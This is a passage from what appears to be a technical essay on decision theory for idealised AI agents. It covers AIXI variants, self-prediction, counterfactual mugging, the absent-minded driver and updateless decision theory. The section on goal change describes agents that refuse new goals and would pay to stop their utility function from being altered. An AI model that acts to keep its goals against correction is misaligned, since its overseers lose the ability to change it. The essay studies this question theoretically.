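The loss from a wrong utility function is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is now the largest error in the utility of a single step. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent may misjudge the total value of any plan by up to 0.1. It could then choose a plan that is worse by 0.2, by overrating that plan and underrating a better one. This limit is the same at every step. Wrong beliefs can cause a larger loss, because an error about one observation affects every later prediction. If the agent's probabilities for the next observation are always within 0.01 of the true ones, the corresponding limit is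 about 1.65.

These results cover only wrong beliefs about what the agent will observe. The agent still knows exactly how each new policy would behave. An agent that misjudged a new version of its own program could choose a bad successor while trying to choose the best one, and this error seems closer to the imperfection that grows.

Tětek and colleagues' result is consistent with the 2016 theorem. If ε is zero, their bound is zero at every step, which gives the original result. But they show that an almost perfect agent can still do more than slight harm in the long run.

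How serious this is depends on the reason for discounting. If the agent really cares less about later steps, it has lost at most ε by its own standards. But if its designers care about the distant future and introduced the discount only to make planning manageable, the later losses matter to them. With a fixed horizon and equal weights, the same argument allows no growth in the loss, because an expected loss at a later step counts in full at the start.

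The bound also describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this far. They compare the self-modifying agent with one that cannot change itself and stays within ε of the best at every history, so only the fixed agent has a guarantee about its later behaviour. It is an open question whether ordinary mistakes would accumulate this way, and they suggest studying errors of random size to find out.

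Knowing about its own errors might make the agent more cautious about changing itself. But it would have to reason about those errors with the same faulty methods.

### When the goal will change anyway

A realistic agent refuses a new goal if it has the choice, but sometimes it knows that its goal will change whatever it does. An earlier forum post by Heinisch, *Universal agents and utility functions*, compares three agents in this position. Agent 1 maximises its present utility function and assumes it will always do so. Agent 2 scores each step by the utility function it will have at that step. Agent 3 scores the whole history by the utility function it will have at the horizon.

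Heinisch tested the agents with the Simpleton Gambit, a problem from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. The agent can have maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same action. Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 2 accepts if the later gain outweighs any immediate loss. Heinisch nevertheless preferred Agent 2 because Agent 1 makes plans that it predictably won't carry out. He invited readers to find flaws in Agent 2.

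A commenter proposed a fourth agent, which scores the future by its present utility function but predicts each later choice using the utility function it will have then. Heinisch at first thought this was the same as Agent 2, but he and the commenter eventually agreed on a corrected formula. The fourth agent rejects the Simpleton Gambit. It is a sophisticated planner, like the one that foresees its own changing discount weights, and it scores the future the way Everitt and colleagues later called realistic.

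Another example from the discussion shows how it differs from Agent 1. The agent chooses A or B twice, and a program changes the agent's utility function between the choices.

| Choices | Utility before the change | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 chooses A first because it expects to choose A again and get 10. After the change it prefers B, so it ends up with −1 by its original utility function. The fourth agent foresees that it will choose B the second time whatever it does now. Starting with A is therefore worth −1 and starting with B is worth 1, so it chooses B. It would give up as much as 9 at the start to prevent the change.

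To predict its later choices in this way, the agent needs a reliable model of its later self. Heinisch doubted that AIXI could form one, since the original design leaves the agent out of its environment. Such prediction is also useful if something will corrupt the agent's actions without changing its goal.

### Whose values should count?

Realistic agents always judge outcomes by their present goals. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, so they consider it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well. This is a sensible measure if the designers chose the right function, but it doesn't settle how someone should decide when she expects her values to change.

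In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks whether a person whose values change over time should make decisions using her past, present or future values, or some mixture. He came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, because he knew becoming a parent might change what he cared about.

In one case, Fernando can sign a binding agreement now to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires. He now wants the money to go to charity, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give it to his children. A realistic planner would sign, because it judges the result by Fernando's present values and foresees that he would otherwise change his mind. If only his later values counted, he should refuse.

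Using later values has its own difficulties, because the agent may later prefer whichever option it didn't choose. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the values of the agent's different selves. In a simple version for the agent that can adopt an easily satisfied goal, its present goal has weight w and its later goal has weight 1 − w. If the agent adopts the new goal, each later step is worth 0.2 by the present goal and 1 by the new one, for an average of 1 − 0.8w. If it keeps its present goal, its later goal is the same, so each step is worth 0.7 whatever the value of w. Considering only the later steps, the agent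 should adopt the new goal if w is below 0.375 and keep its present goal if w is above 0.375.

For this calculation, we need a reason for choosing one weight over another. We must also assume that we can compare numbers from different utility functions, so that full satisfaction of an easy goal counts for more than 0.7 on the old scale. Pettigrew treats both as substantial problems. The hedonistic agent relies on the same comparison, because its only reason for preferring the new goal is that 1 is larger than 0.7.

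People can also have preferences about their own values. Pettigrew describes Giang, who cares about seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but would like to become slightly more frivolous. Giang expects that spending time with his friend Gail would have this effect. A modification-independent utility function cannot express this wish, because it gives the same value to two histories that differ only in which goals the agent has adopted. If the wish is part of Giang's present utility, he could choose to change his values even though he foresees exactly how he will act afterwards.

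## Should the agent choose its later actions in the plan, or predict them?

A realistic agent foresees how it would act after a change to itself, so it has to predict some of its later actions. Nested maximisation instead sets each later action in the plan to whatever scores best, as if deciding now were enough to make it happen. An agent could choose only its present action and predict the rest, like someone who considers how often she will actually go to the gym before paying for a year's membership.

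The two methods differ in how they value a history at which the agent still has choices to make:

Nested maximisation: V(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a)

One-step planning: V(h) = Σₐ ζ(a | h) · Q(h, a)

Here ζ is the agent's model of itself, and ζ(a | h) is the probability it gives to taking action a after history h. Under both methods, the agent now takes the action with the highest Q. One-step planning considers the whole future but maximises over only a single action.

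The earlier calculation for a later self with reliability q used one-step planning and took q as given. An agent with a self-model can instead learn q from its own record.

### The radioactive room

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) uses an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. A robot has to clean up a nuclear disaster site where some rooms are so radioactive that they flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave.

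Suppose a visit to one of these rooms is worth 1 if the robot carries the waste out and −4 if it drops the waste, and staying out is worth 0. The radiation makes the robot drop the waste half the time, so each visit is worth −1.5 on average.

If the robot uses nested maximisation, it scores a visit at 1, because the best action in the room is to carry the waste out. It enters, and half the time it drops the waste. If its history records what it actually did, the robot correctly learns that dropping waste causes a spill and that carrying it out doesn't. But like AIXI, it has no hypotheses about its own later actions, so it can't learn that it is likely to drop the waste. At the next room it again scores a visit at 1, and it keeps going back, planning, in Wyeth's words, to "just behave properly" this time.

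A robot that predicts its own actions can learn from the same history. Once it expects to drop the waste on more than one visit in five, it scores a visit below 0 and stays out.

Wyeth meant the example as an improvement on the Heating Up game, a thought experiment by Nate Soares. In that game, a box destroys its prizes if it detects heat from the agent's computation. Soares argued that AIXI could not understand this danger, because it doesn't know that hardware computes its actions. Wyeth replies that a practical version of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn the connection from experience, as it would any other effect of its actions. Radiation is a harder problem because it changes the actions themselves.

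Another remedy keeps nested maximisation but changes the agent's record of its past actions. At every step, Hardened AIXI, which Wyeth developed with Hutter, calculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step. If it chose to carry the waste and a spill followed, it can treat the spill as an effect of the room on agents that try to carry waste.

One-step planning has no such correction for the present action. If something always swaps the robot's left and right turns, a robot that wants to go left will choose left and go right. Wyeth finds this fairly reasonable because he thinks a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants to take if it has control. He also describes two kinds of corruption that don't harm the choice. If the agent has no control at all, every choice is equally good. If each action has the same small chance of changing into another, the best choice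 is still the action the agent wants.

### An agent that learns its own policy

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of AIXI built around one-step planning. The agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's usual weights on environments and adds weights on the policies it might be following. It updates the weights on environments using what it observes, and the weights on policies using what it does. Its self-model, ζ, is the weighted average of the policies.

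Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q. That action is at least as good as the one the self-model predicted, because a maximum is never below an average. The new action becomes part of the history, so the self-model learns to predict better actions, which the agent then improves on. Catt and colleagues regard AIXI's method as wasteful because it replans from scratch after each observation.

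The example with two arms shows how this can lead an agent to explore. Suppose the agent plays the two-pull game many times, with a new unknown arm in each game, and scores each game separately. It gives weight 0.4 to the hypothesis that on second pulls it always chooses the better arm on its evidence, and weight 0.6 to the hypothesis that it chooses at random. Its expected reliability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Trying the unknown arm is worthwhile only if expected reliability is above 0.75, so the agent starts with the safe arm.

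On the second pull the agent maximises and chooses the better arm. This choice was certain under the first hypothesis and had probability one half under the second, so the weight of the first rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The agent's expected reliability is now about 0.79, and in the next game it tries the unknown arm.

Catt and colleagues prove that, on the histories Self-AIXI produces, the expected gap between the values of its policy and AIXI's shrinks to zero. In their experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a practical approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

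The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. It also assumes a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent's predicted conduct must not fall much further short of the best possible after the actions it avoids than after the actions it takes. If γ is 0.9, the expected shortfall can be at most about 11% larger. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases, but do not prove it. Wyeth calls the condition inscrutable and says it essentially assumes the conclusion.

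### Putting the agent on its own list

The assumption that the agent considers its own policy is hard to satisfy. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to the list changes the self-model, which changes the scores and may change the actions. If they do change, the policy we added is no longer the one the agent follows. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two agents that model each other.

Researchers call this the grain of truth problem. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive weight, however small, to the process that generates its history. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that its predictions converge to the true probabilities. The theorem doesn't require the world to be stable, so it also covers an agent that is still learning.

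Reflective oracles solve the problem by making the list large enough to include the agents that use it. The list contains every machine that can consult the oracle. We then need to show that an agent planning with this list is itself such a machine.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's two actions have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.4. The agent describes a machine that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the machine simulates the first action and prints 1 with a probability equal to the resulting utility, otherwise 0. On tails, it simulates the second action and prints 0 with a probability equal to the resulting utility, and 1 otherwise. The machine prints 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and takes the first action if the answer is yes.

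The simulated futures can include the agent's own later questions to the oracle. If two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then chooses at random too. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give Self-AIXI a list that contains its own policy, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* does the same. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs on its own list can use.

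Without an oracle, an agent that predicts its own actions may fail to learn something very simple. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, which applies a single universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations. It still plans by nested maximisation, but it updates its weights on its actions as well as its observations.

An agent that updates on its own actions as well as its observations can fail to learn how its environment works. Suppose that each observation copies the agent's last action, and that the agent starts with equal weight on two hypotheses. The first gives every action a probability of 0.5 and a copy a probability of 1. The second gives each action the agent takes a probability of 0.9, but gives a copy a probability of only 0.6. At each step, the first hypothesis assigns what happens a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the second assigns it 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. After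 50 steps, the second has about 47 times the weight of the first, and the agent is only about 60% confident that the next observation will be a copy. An agent that updated only on observations would soon have learned the copying rule.

A wide prior will often include a third hypothesis that combines the strengths of these two. But Wyeth and Hutter, adapting an earlier result about predicting sequences, prove that some sequences of actions keep joint AIXI's beliefs from ever settling on the copying rule. No computer could produce these sequences, but no computer can produce all of joint AIXI's actions either, so joint AIXI might choose one of them. Nobody knows whether it ever would.

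Part of the problem goes away if joint AIXI rescales its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. It then learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this probably doesn't extend to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

### When an action is also evidence

An agent can also benefit from updating on its own actions, because they may be evidence about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns the agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. But the copy runs the same program, so if the agent cooperates, the copy will almost certainly cooperate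 too.

An agent that follows *evidential* decision theory uses this information, while one that follows *causal* decision theory ignores it. Suppose the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability p. An evidential agent scores cooperating at 2p and defecting at p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, so it cooperates if p is above 0.75. A causal agent defects whatever p is.

In *sequential action-evidential decision theory*, the agent applies the same idea to a series of choices. It keeps nested maximisation, but calculates the probability of each observation from beliefs updated on its actions, including the imagined actions in the plan. Joint AIXI and the ideal agent that Meulemans and colleagues define both plan this way. Neither consults its self-model when it plans, so both would return to the radioactive room.

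Wyeth's proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines one-step planning, a reflective oracle, and a single prior over actions and observations. It can learn from the radioactive room because it predicts its later actions, and the oracle prevents the failure that may occur in joint AIXI.

With an oracle, it matters less whether the agent starts with one prior or two separate ones. Wyeth shows that each arrangement gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The agent can therefore start by treating itself as either separate from the world or connected to it, and still learn that the opposite is true.

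But the fraction may be very small, so the choice can still matter before the agent has learned much. Suppose the shortest program for the agent is 1,000 bits long and the shortest for an environment that contains a copy of it is 1,400 bits long. Described separately, they take 2,400 bits. A joint description includes the agent's program only once and might take 1,500. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives this universe far more weight when the two are described together. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the upper limit on the agent's total prediction error also falls from 2,400 bits to 1,500. They warn that the actual error may be well below either limit, but they prove that the joint predictions are never worse than the separate ones when averaged over universes weighted by the joint prior.

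### Sink or swim

One-step planning also has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an example suggested by a forum user called Diffractor. An agent on an island would like to be on the next one, but would much rather stay than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, so once in the water it could swim across, but it could also let itself sink.

Wyeth gives no numbers, but suppose staying is worth 0.5, crossing is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. Nested maximisation scores jumping at 1, because the best action in the water is to swim. A one-step planner that predicts it will swim with probability p scores jumping at p, so it jumps only if p is above 0.5.

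If p is 0.4, the agent stays. If it had jumped, it would have swum, since in the water it would plan one step ahead and compare 1 for swimming with 0 for not swimming. But because it stays, it never observes what it does in the water, so p never has to change, and its self-model may be accurate about everything it actually does.

In the repeated game with two arms, the agent learned to trust itself because both of its hypotheses treated all second pulls alike, so what it did after pulling the safe arm was evidence of what it would do after pulling the unknown one. An agent that has never been in the water may have no comparable evidence. The example shows how the condition in Catt and colleagues' proof can fail. If there is only one chance to jump, the agent's later choices cannot lose any value after it stays, but after it jumps, its predicted behavior is worth 0.4 when it could have had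 1, a shortfall of 0.6.

As a compromise, the agent can maximise over its next few actions and predict the rest. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent a k-step planner. With k = 2, the agent chooses both whether to jump and whether to swim, so it jumps.

A longer swim needs a larger k. Suppose crossing takes ten strokes, and the agent gives itself a 90% chance of continuing at each one. A one-step planner scores jumping at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the agent instead chooses the jump and the first four strokes together, it has only six strokes left to predict, and jumping scores about 0.53. The agent therefore jumps only if k is at least 5.

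Meulemans and colleagues show that, under further assumptions about the agent's beliefs, a k-step planner eventually does as well as one that plans without limit. The self-model learns to predict the results of k-step planning. Planning another k steps on top of that prediction has the effect of planning 2k steps ahead, and so on.

But the same compromise brings back the problem of the radioactive room. If k is large enough to cover the robot's actions inside the room, the robot again assumes that it will carry the waste out. Wyeth concludes that the trade-offs seem inherent. An agent can't allow for losing control of its later actions if it sets them in the plan, but it may miss something it could easily have done if it only predicts them.

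### Can confidence in itself save the agent?

Wyeth tried to prove that a one-step planner will do well if it is sure enough of its own method. His theorem covered deterministic environments in which the agent gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true account of the environment and of its own policy. It stated that the agent's policy is arbitrarily close to optimal if δ is small enough.

He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof repeatedly replaces the value of the agent's policy with the value of the best next action. This replacement is valid only if the agent scores each action correctly, but the agent may underestimate the actions it doesn't take.

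The island example shows how serious this gap can be. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows a careful policy, which never jumps but would swim if it found itself in the water. It gives the remaining 1% to a faulty policy, which jumps half the time and then sinks. If the agent imagines jumping and updates on that action, it rules out the careful policy, which never jumps, and is left with only the faulty one. Jumping therefore scores 0, and the agent stays.

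The agent therefore follows the careful policy exactly. Each time it stays, it becomes more certain of this, but it still scores jumping at 0. However certain it becomes, it still gets 0.5 instead of 1, so greater confidence of this kind is not enough. If it did not treat the jump as evidence about itself, it would score jumping at 0.99. Wyeth notes that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Self-AIXI should update its self-model on the action it is considering, although they seem to intend that it should.

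A related problem is that beliefs conditional on an action are undefined if the agent gives that action zero probability. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the prior to give every history positive probability, which it does if it includes a universe where everything happens at random. Wyeth's prior also meets this requirement, but he considers it an open problem what the agent will conclude about actions it has become almost certain it won't take.

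Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that a special "cooperative" kind of reflective oracle might repair it. None of the titles of his forum posts from June to August 2026 suggests a repair. Other researchers have worked without this theorem on the broader problem of how an agent might come to trust itself over many steps.

### Beliefs that the agent never tests

Nested maximisation doesn't protect an agent from every untested belief. Leike and Hutter describe *dogmatic priors*, which can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. Such a prior gives a large weight to environments in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy yields more than a small amount of reward, the agent keeps to it and never finds out whether departing would have had that result.

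Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of 0.6, and the agent assigns probability one half to the unknown arm being a trap. If it is a trap, pulling it once makes both arms give 0 from then on. If it isn't, it always gives 1. Pulling it therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 per step, less than the safe arm's 0.6, so the agent never tries it. When the unknown arm was merely bad, a long enough horizon made a trial worthwhile because the agent could go back to the safe arm. A longer horizon doesn't help here, because the trap reduces the safe arm's reward to 0 too. The agent's belief in the trap also never weakens, because the safe arm gives 0.6 whether or not there is a trap.

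The agent on the island is in a similar position, except that its false belief is about itself. Wyeth finds this more jarring because the agent could have been designed to trust itself. I think he is right to treat the two cases differently, because the agent with two arms would have to risk a real trap to learn the truth, while the agent on the island would be endangered in the water only by its own choice.

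One remedy for both cases is to make the agent explore. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the real one. This randomness makes the agent explore enough to learn any environment on its list. If several such agents play against each other, each eventually comes close to the best response to the others.

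Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, add a simpler kind of exploration to Self-AIXI, in which the agent takes a completely random action with a small probability τ at each step. They call Catt and colleagues' original assumptions unjustified. Assuming only a grain of truth, they prove that the agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best policy for the real environment if τ is small enough.

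The proof works because no action is ever off-policy. With two actions and τ = 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 0.05 at every step, so any particular series of three actions has a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. If the agent's predictions were badly wrong after such a series, its predictions as a whole would be wrong too, and the grain of truth rules that out in the long run, so we don't need to assume that the agent is sensible off-policy. This doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem, because that theorem concerns an agent that never acts at random.

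Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, takes prediction further. It directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without a model of the world or of its own policy, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They prove the same kind of result for it, again with random exploration and a grain of truth. But it can go wrong if it learns from a history that another policy produced. It may then score each action by what followed under that policy, so if that policy always sank after jumping, AIQI would stay on the island.

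Random exploration is dangerous when mistakes are permanent. On the island, an agent with τ = 0.1 will eventually jump, with a 5% chance of sinking. If it keeps crossing between the islands, it will more likely than not have drowned after 14 crossings. The proof still holds if the agent drowns, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, and no policy can do better after drowning. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI partly for this reason, noting that agents that meet the usual, stricter standards are certain to die.

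## When would the agent prefer that its later self did not update?

The agent on the island does badly because it has a false belief about itself. An agent can also do badly when its beliefs are correct, its later self updates without error and each choice is the best one available at the time. This can happen when the environment responds to what the agent would have done after a different observation, or when the agent can't tell which of several decisions it is facing.

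### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem of counterfactual mugging in 2009. A being called Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. In the version from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows all of this.

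Suppose utility equals money gained. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.

Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent updates, so it gives tails a probability of zero. Paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses. Omega can predict this, so the agent would have received nothing after tails.

The value of a policy has one part for each result of the toss:

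W(π) = 0.5 · H + 0.5 · T

where H is the utility after heads and T the utility after tails. Paying after heads lowers H by 10 but raises T from 0 to 100, and the later self ignores T because it knows that the coin did not land tails. Of the four conditions for step-by-step planning, the one that fails is actions only. The agent's utility is constant, its memory is intact and it updates correctly.

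If the agent can bind its later self before the toss, it will. Binding is an action the agent has actually taken, so ordinary nested maximisation handles it, assigning 45 to binding and 0 to not binding. The agent would give up any amount below $45 for a device that forced it to pay after heads. It could also rewrite its own program to the same effect.

Omega's predictions need not be perfect for paying to be the better policy. If they are correct with probability q, a policy of paying is worth 50q − 5. A policy of refusing is worth 50(1 − q), because Omega sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is better whenever q is above 0.55.

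Updating can also leave an agent open to threats. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that updates on the release pays. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus, which he would not do if the agent had a policy of refusing.

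Soares and Fallenstein show that such an agent can repair itself for problems that begin later, but has no reason to do so for problems that have already begun. Suppose Omega copied the agent's program yesterday and will base its prediction on the copy, and the agent can rewrite itself today. An agent that considers only what its actions cause will conclude that it cannot influence the copy. It declines to rewrite itself because doing so would cost $5 on average and gain nothing. The copy reasons in the same way, so Omega predicts a refusal. An agent that expected the copy to reach the same decision as itself would have rewritten its program and gained $45 on average.

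### The absent-minded driver

In the absent-minded driver problem, the condition that fails is memory, and nobody predicts the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He gets home by taking the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

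Suppose first that he can't randomise. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting would be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and he now wants to exit. But if he reasons this way at every intersection, he would have left the highway at the first one, so he must be there now and ought to continue. If he always continues, though, he could again be at either intersection, and he has the same reason to exit as before.

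He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best value of p is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 4/3.

The conflict remains once he is on the road. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first intersection. If he is there, continuing with probability p from now on is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. His estimate is therefore

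α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The value of p that maximises this depends on α:

| Belief that he is at the first intersection (α) | Best probability of continuing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 3/7 or less | 0 |

The driver should certainly exit at the second intersection, so the more likely he thinks it is that he is there, the more he wants to exit. He keeps to his plan only if he is sure he is at the first intersection, a belief Piccione and Rubinstein find unreasonable.

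They suggest two ways to set α. One is to count intersections over many trips. A driver who follows the plan reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so α is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. He then wants to continue with probability 1/3, which appears to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he follows this reasoning whenever he reaches an intersection, his average payoff per trip will be only 1, less than the 4/3 he expected at the bar.

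The alternative is to count trips and divide the probability of each trip equally between the intersections it passes through. This makes α equal to 2/3, and he still wants to change his plan, this time to continue with probability 5/12. Counting trips can also lead him to accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose a coin decides whether he takes a road with one stop or a road with two, and he can't tell the stops apart. At each stop he thinks he is equally likely to be on either road, so he accepts a bet that gains $1.10 on the one-stop road and loses $1 on the other. On the two-stop road he makes the bet twice and loses $2, so he loses an average of 45 cents a trip.

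If the driver bases his beliefs on counting intersections, the only plan he won't want to revise on the road is to exit with probability 5/9. Evaluated at the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

### Is there really a paradox?

*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) argues that the driver's reasoning at the bar and his reasoning on the road differ but do not conflict. On this view, he controls only what he does at the current intersection, so he makes a mistake if he also chooses a probability for the other one. He should treat his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed, while recognising that the same reasoning will apply there.

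Suppose he expects to follow the plan at the other intersection, and α is 0.6. If he exits now, he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and this is the first intersection, he will exit at the next with probability 1/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as exiting, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other probability of exiting passes this test. The result depends on counting intersections to set α. If α is instead 2/3, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so he would abandon the plan.

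The driver values the plan at 4/3 at the bar but 1.6 on the road, even though he always knew he would reach an intersection. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues show that such a change need not be a mistake. At the start of a journey, a passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket with a 1 in 4 chance of winning $100, which loses $5 on average. Half the time he reaches a later point where a $30 ticket has a 1 in 2 chance of winning $100, which gains $20 on average. If he can't tell the two points apart, he should buy a ticket whenever he can, for an average gain of $5 per journey.

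Two other replies support the original plan. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that a well-formulated problem never treats two decisions on the same route as one. He models the driver as two agents who are equally likely to act first. Joseph Halpern assumes the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first intersection, so α is 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They point out that Gilboa's two agents could agree that one always exits and the other always continues. That plan would be worth 2, but a driver who can't tell the intersections apart can't follow it. Against Halpern, they ask why the driver should infer that he is at the first intersection when he wants to change his plan, but infer nothing when he wants to keep it. They think Aumann and colleagues' approach is plausible but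 not compulsory, because the driver must assume that changing his mind at one intersection is no evidence of what he does in identical circumstances at the other.

The approach also has limits. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, changes the assumptions about what the driver can distinguish and finds cases in which the plan that is best at the start fails the test on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein remained undecided about how to resolve the paradox, but they had said in their original paper that committing to the plan from the bar is obviously the right rule of behaviour. The dispute is therefore mainly about how to justify following that plan later.

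### Updateless decision theory

An agent could avoid both problems by not basing its choices on updated beliefs. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed a method that became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. The agent treats its decision as its program's output for a particular input, which includes all its memories and observations. It then considers every possible world in which something runs or predicts that program, and chooses the output that would lead to the best results on average under its prior.

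The first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately. After observation o, its action is

argmaxₐ E[U | my response to o is a]

where E is the expected value under the prior. After heads in counterfactual mugging, the agent compares 45 for the response "pay" with 0 for the response "refuse", and pays. It doesn't deny that the coin landed heads. It uses the observation to identify which response it has to choose, but not to change the weights of the possible worlds. The driver can use the same method to compare probabilities of continuing by their value at the bar. He chooses 2/3 without having to decide how likely he is to be at the first intersection.

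An updateless agent can still learn from experience. Dai gives the example of an urn of five red and five white balls, where the agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn and is scored on accuracy. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red. The agent's response to seeing a red ball first affects its score only in the worlds where that happens, so its best response is to assign a probability of 4/9 to the next ball being red. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, as it must when all four conditions hold.

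UDT 1.0 can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate its own responses. Demski and colleagues give an example in which the agent presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks it to choose again. The agent remembers throughout that it gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times and nothing if the colours differ.

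Suppose the agent thinks it will choose green on the other occasion with probability g, whatever it chooses on this one. Choosing green is then worth $10g and choosing red is worth $5(1 − g), so it chooses green only if g is above 1/3. With g = 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. The agent chooses red both times, which is correct each time given what it expects of the other choice, and gets $5 when it could have had $10.

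The example depends on the experimenter's remark that this is the second time. Without it, the agent would receive the same input both times, so choosing a response would settle both choices, and the agent would choose green. With the remark, the agent chooses responses to two different inputs and may not realise that its responses are likely to match.

In 2010 Dai corrected this with a second version, UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once:

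argmax over π of E[U | my policy is π]

The agent then takes the action that the chosen policy prescribes for what it actually observes. In the button example, there are four policies. Pressing green both times is worth 10, pressing red both times is worth 5, and either mixture is worth 0. The agent therefore chooses green both times, regardless of what it would otherwise have expected itself to do.

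Soares and Fallenstein give a simple argument for choosing policies. An agent that compares all policies can still select the policy of conditioning on every observation and then choosing the best action, while an agent that always conditions on its observations can't select any other policy. The argument assumes that the prior is a good standard for comparing policies, and much of the dispute over updating is about that assumption.

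### Paying for a world that isn't real

The simplest objection is that after heads, the agent knows no one will give it $100, so it pays $10 to benefit a world it knows does not exist.

One reply is that agents that pay do better on average. If Omega makes the offer 100 times with a new toss each time, an agent that pays can expect to gain $4,500, while one that refuses gets nothing. This is persuasive, but it depends on having many tosses. If there is only one and it lands heads, the refuser ends up $10 richer than the payer, and no later toss can make up the difference.

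The defence of resolute planning was stronger than the defence of paying in counterfactual mugging, because even the later self that wanted to abandon the plan gained from it. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, the later self is worse off because the agent is the kind that pays. It can be glad to be that kind of agent only if it gives some weight to what would have happened after tails.

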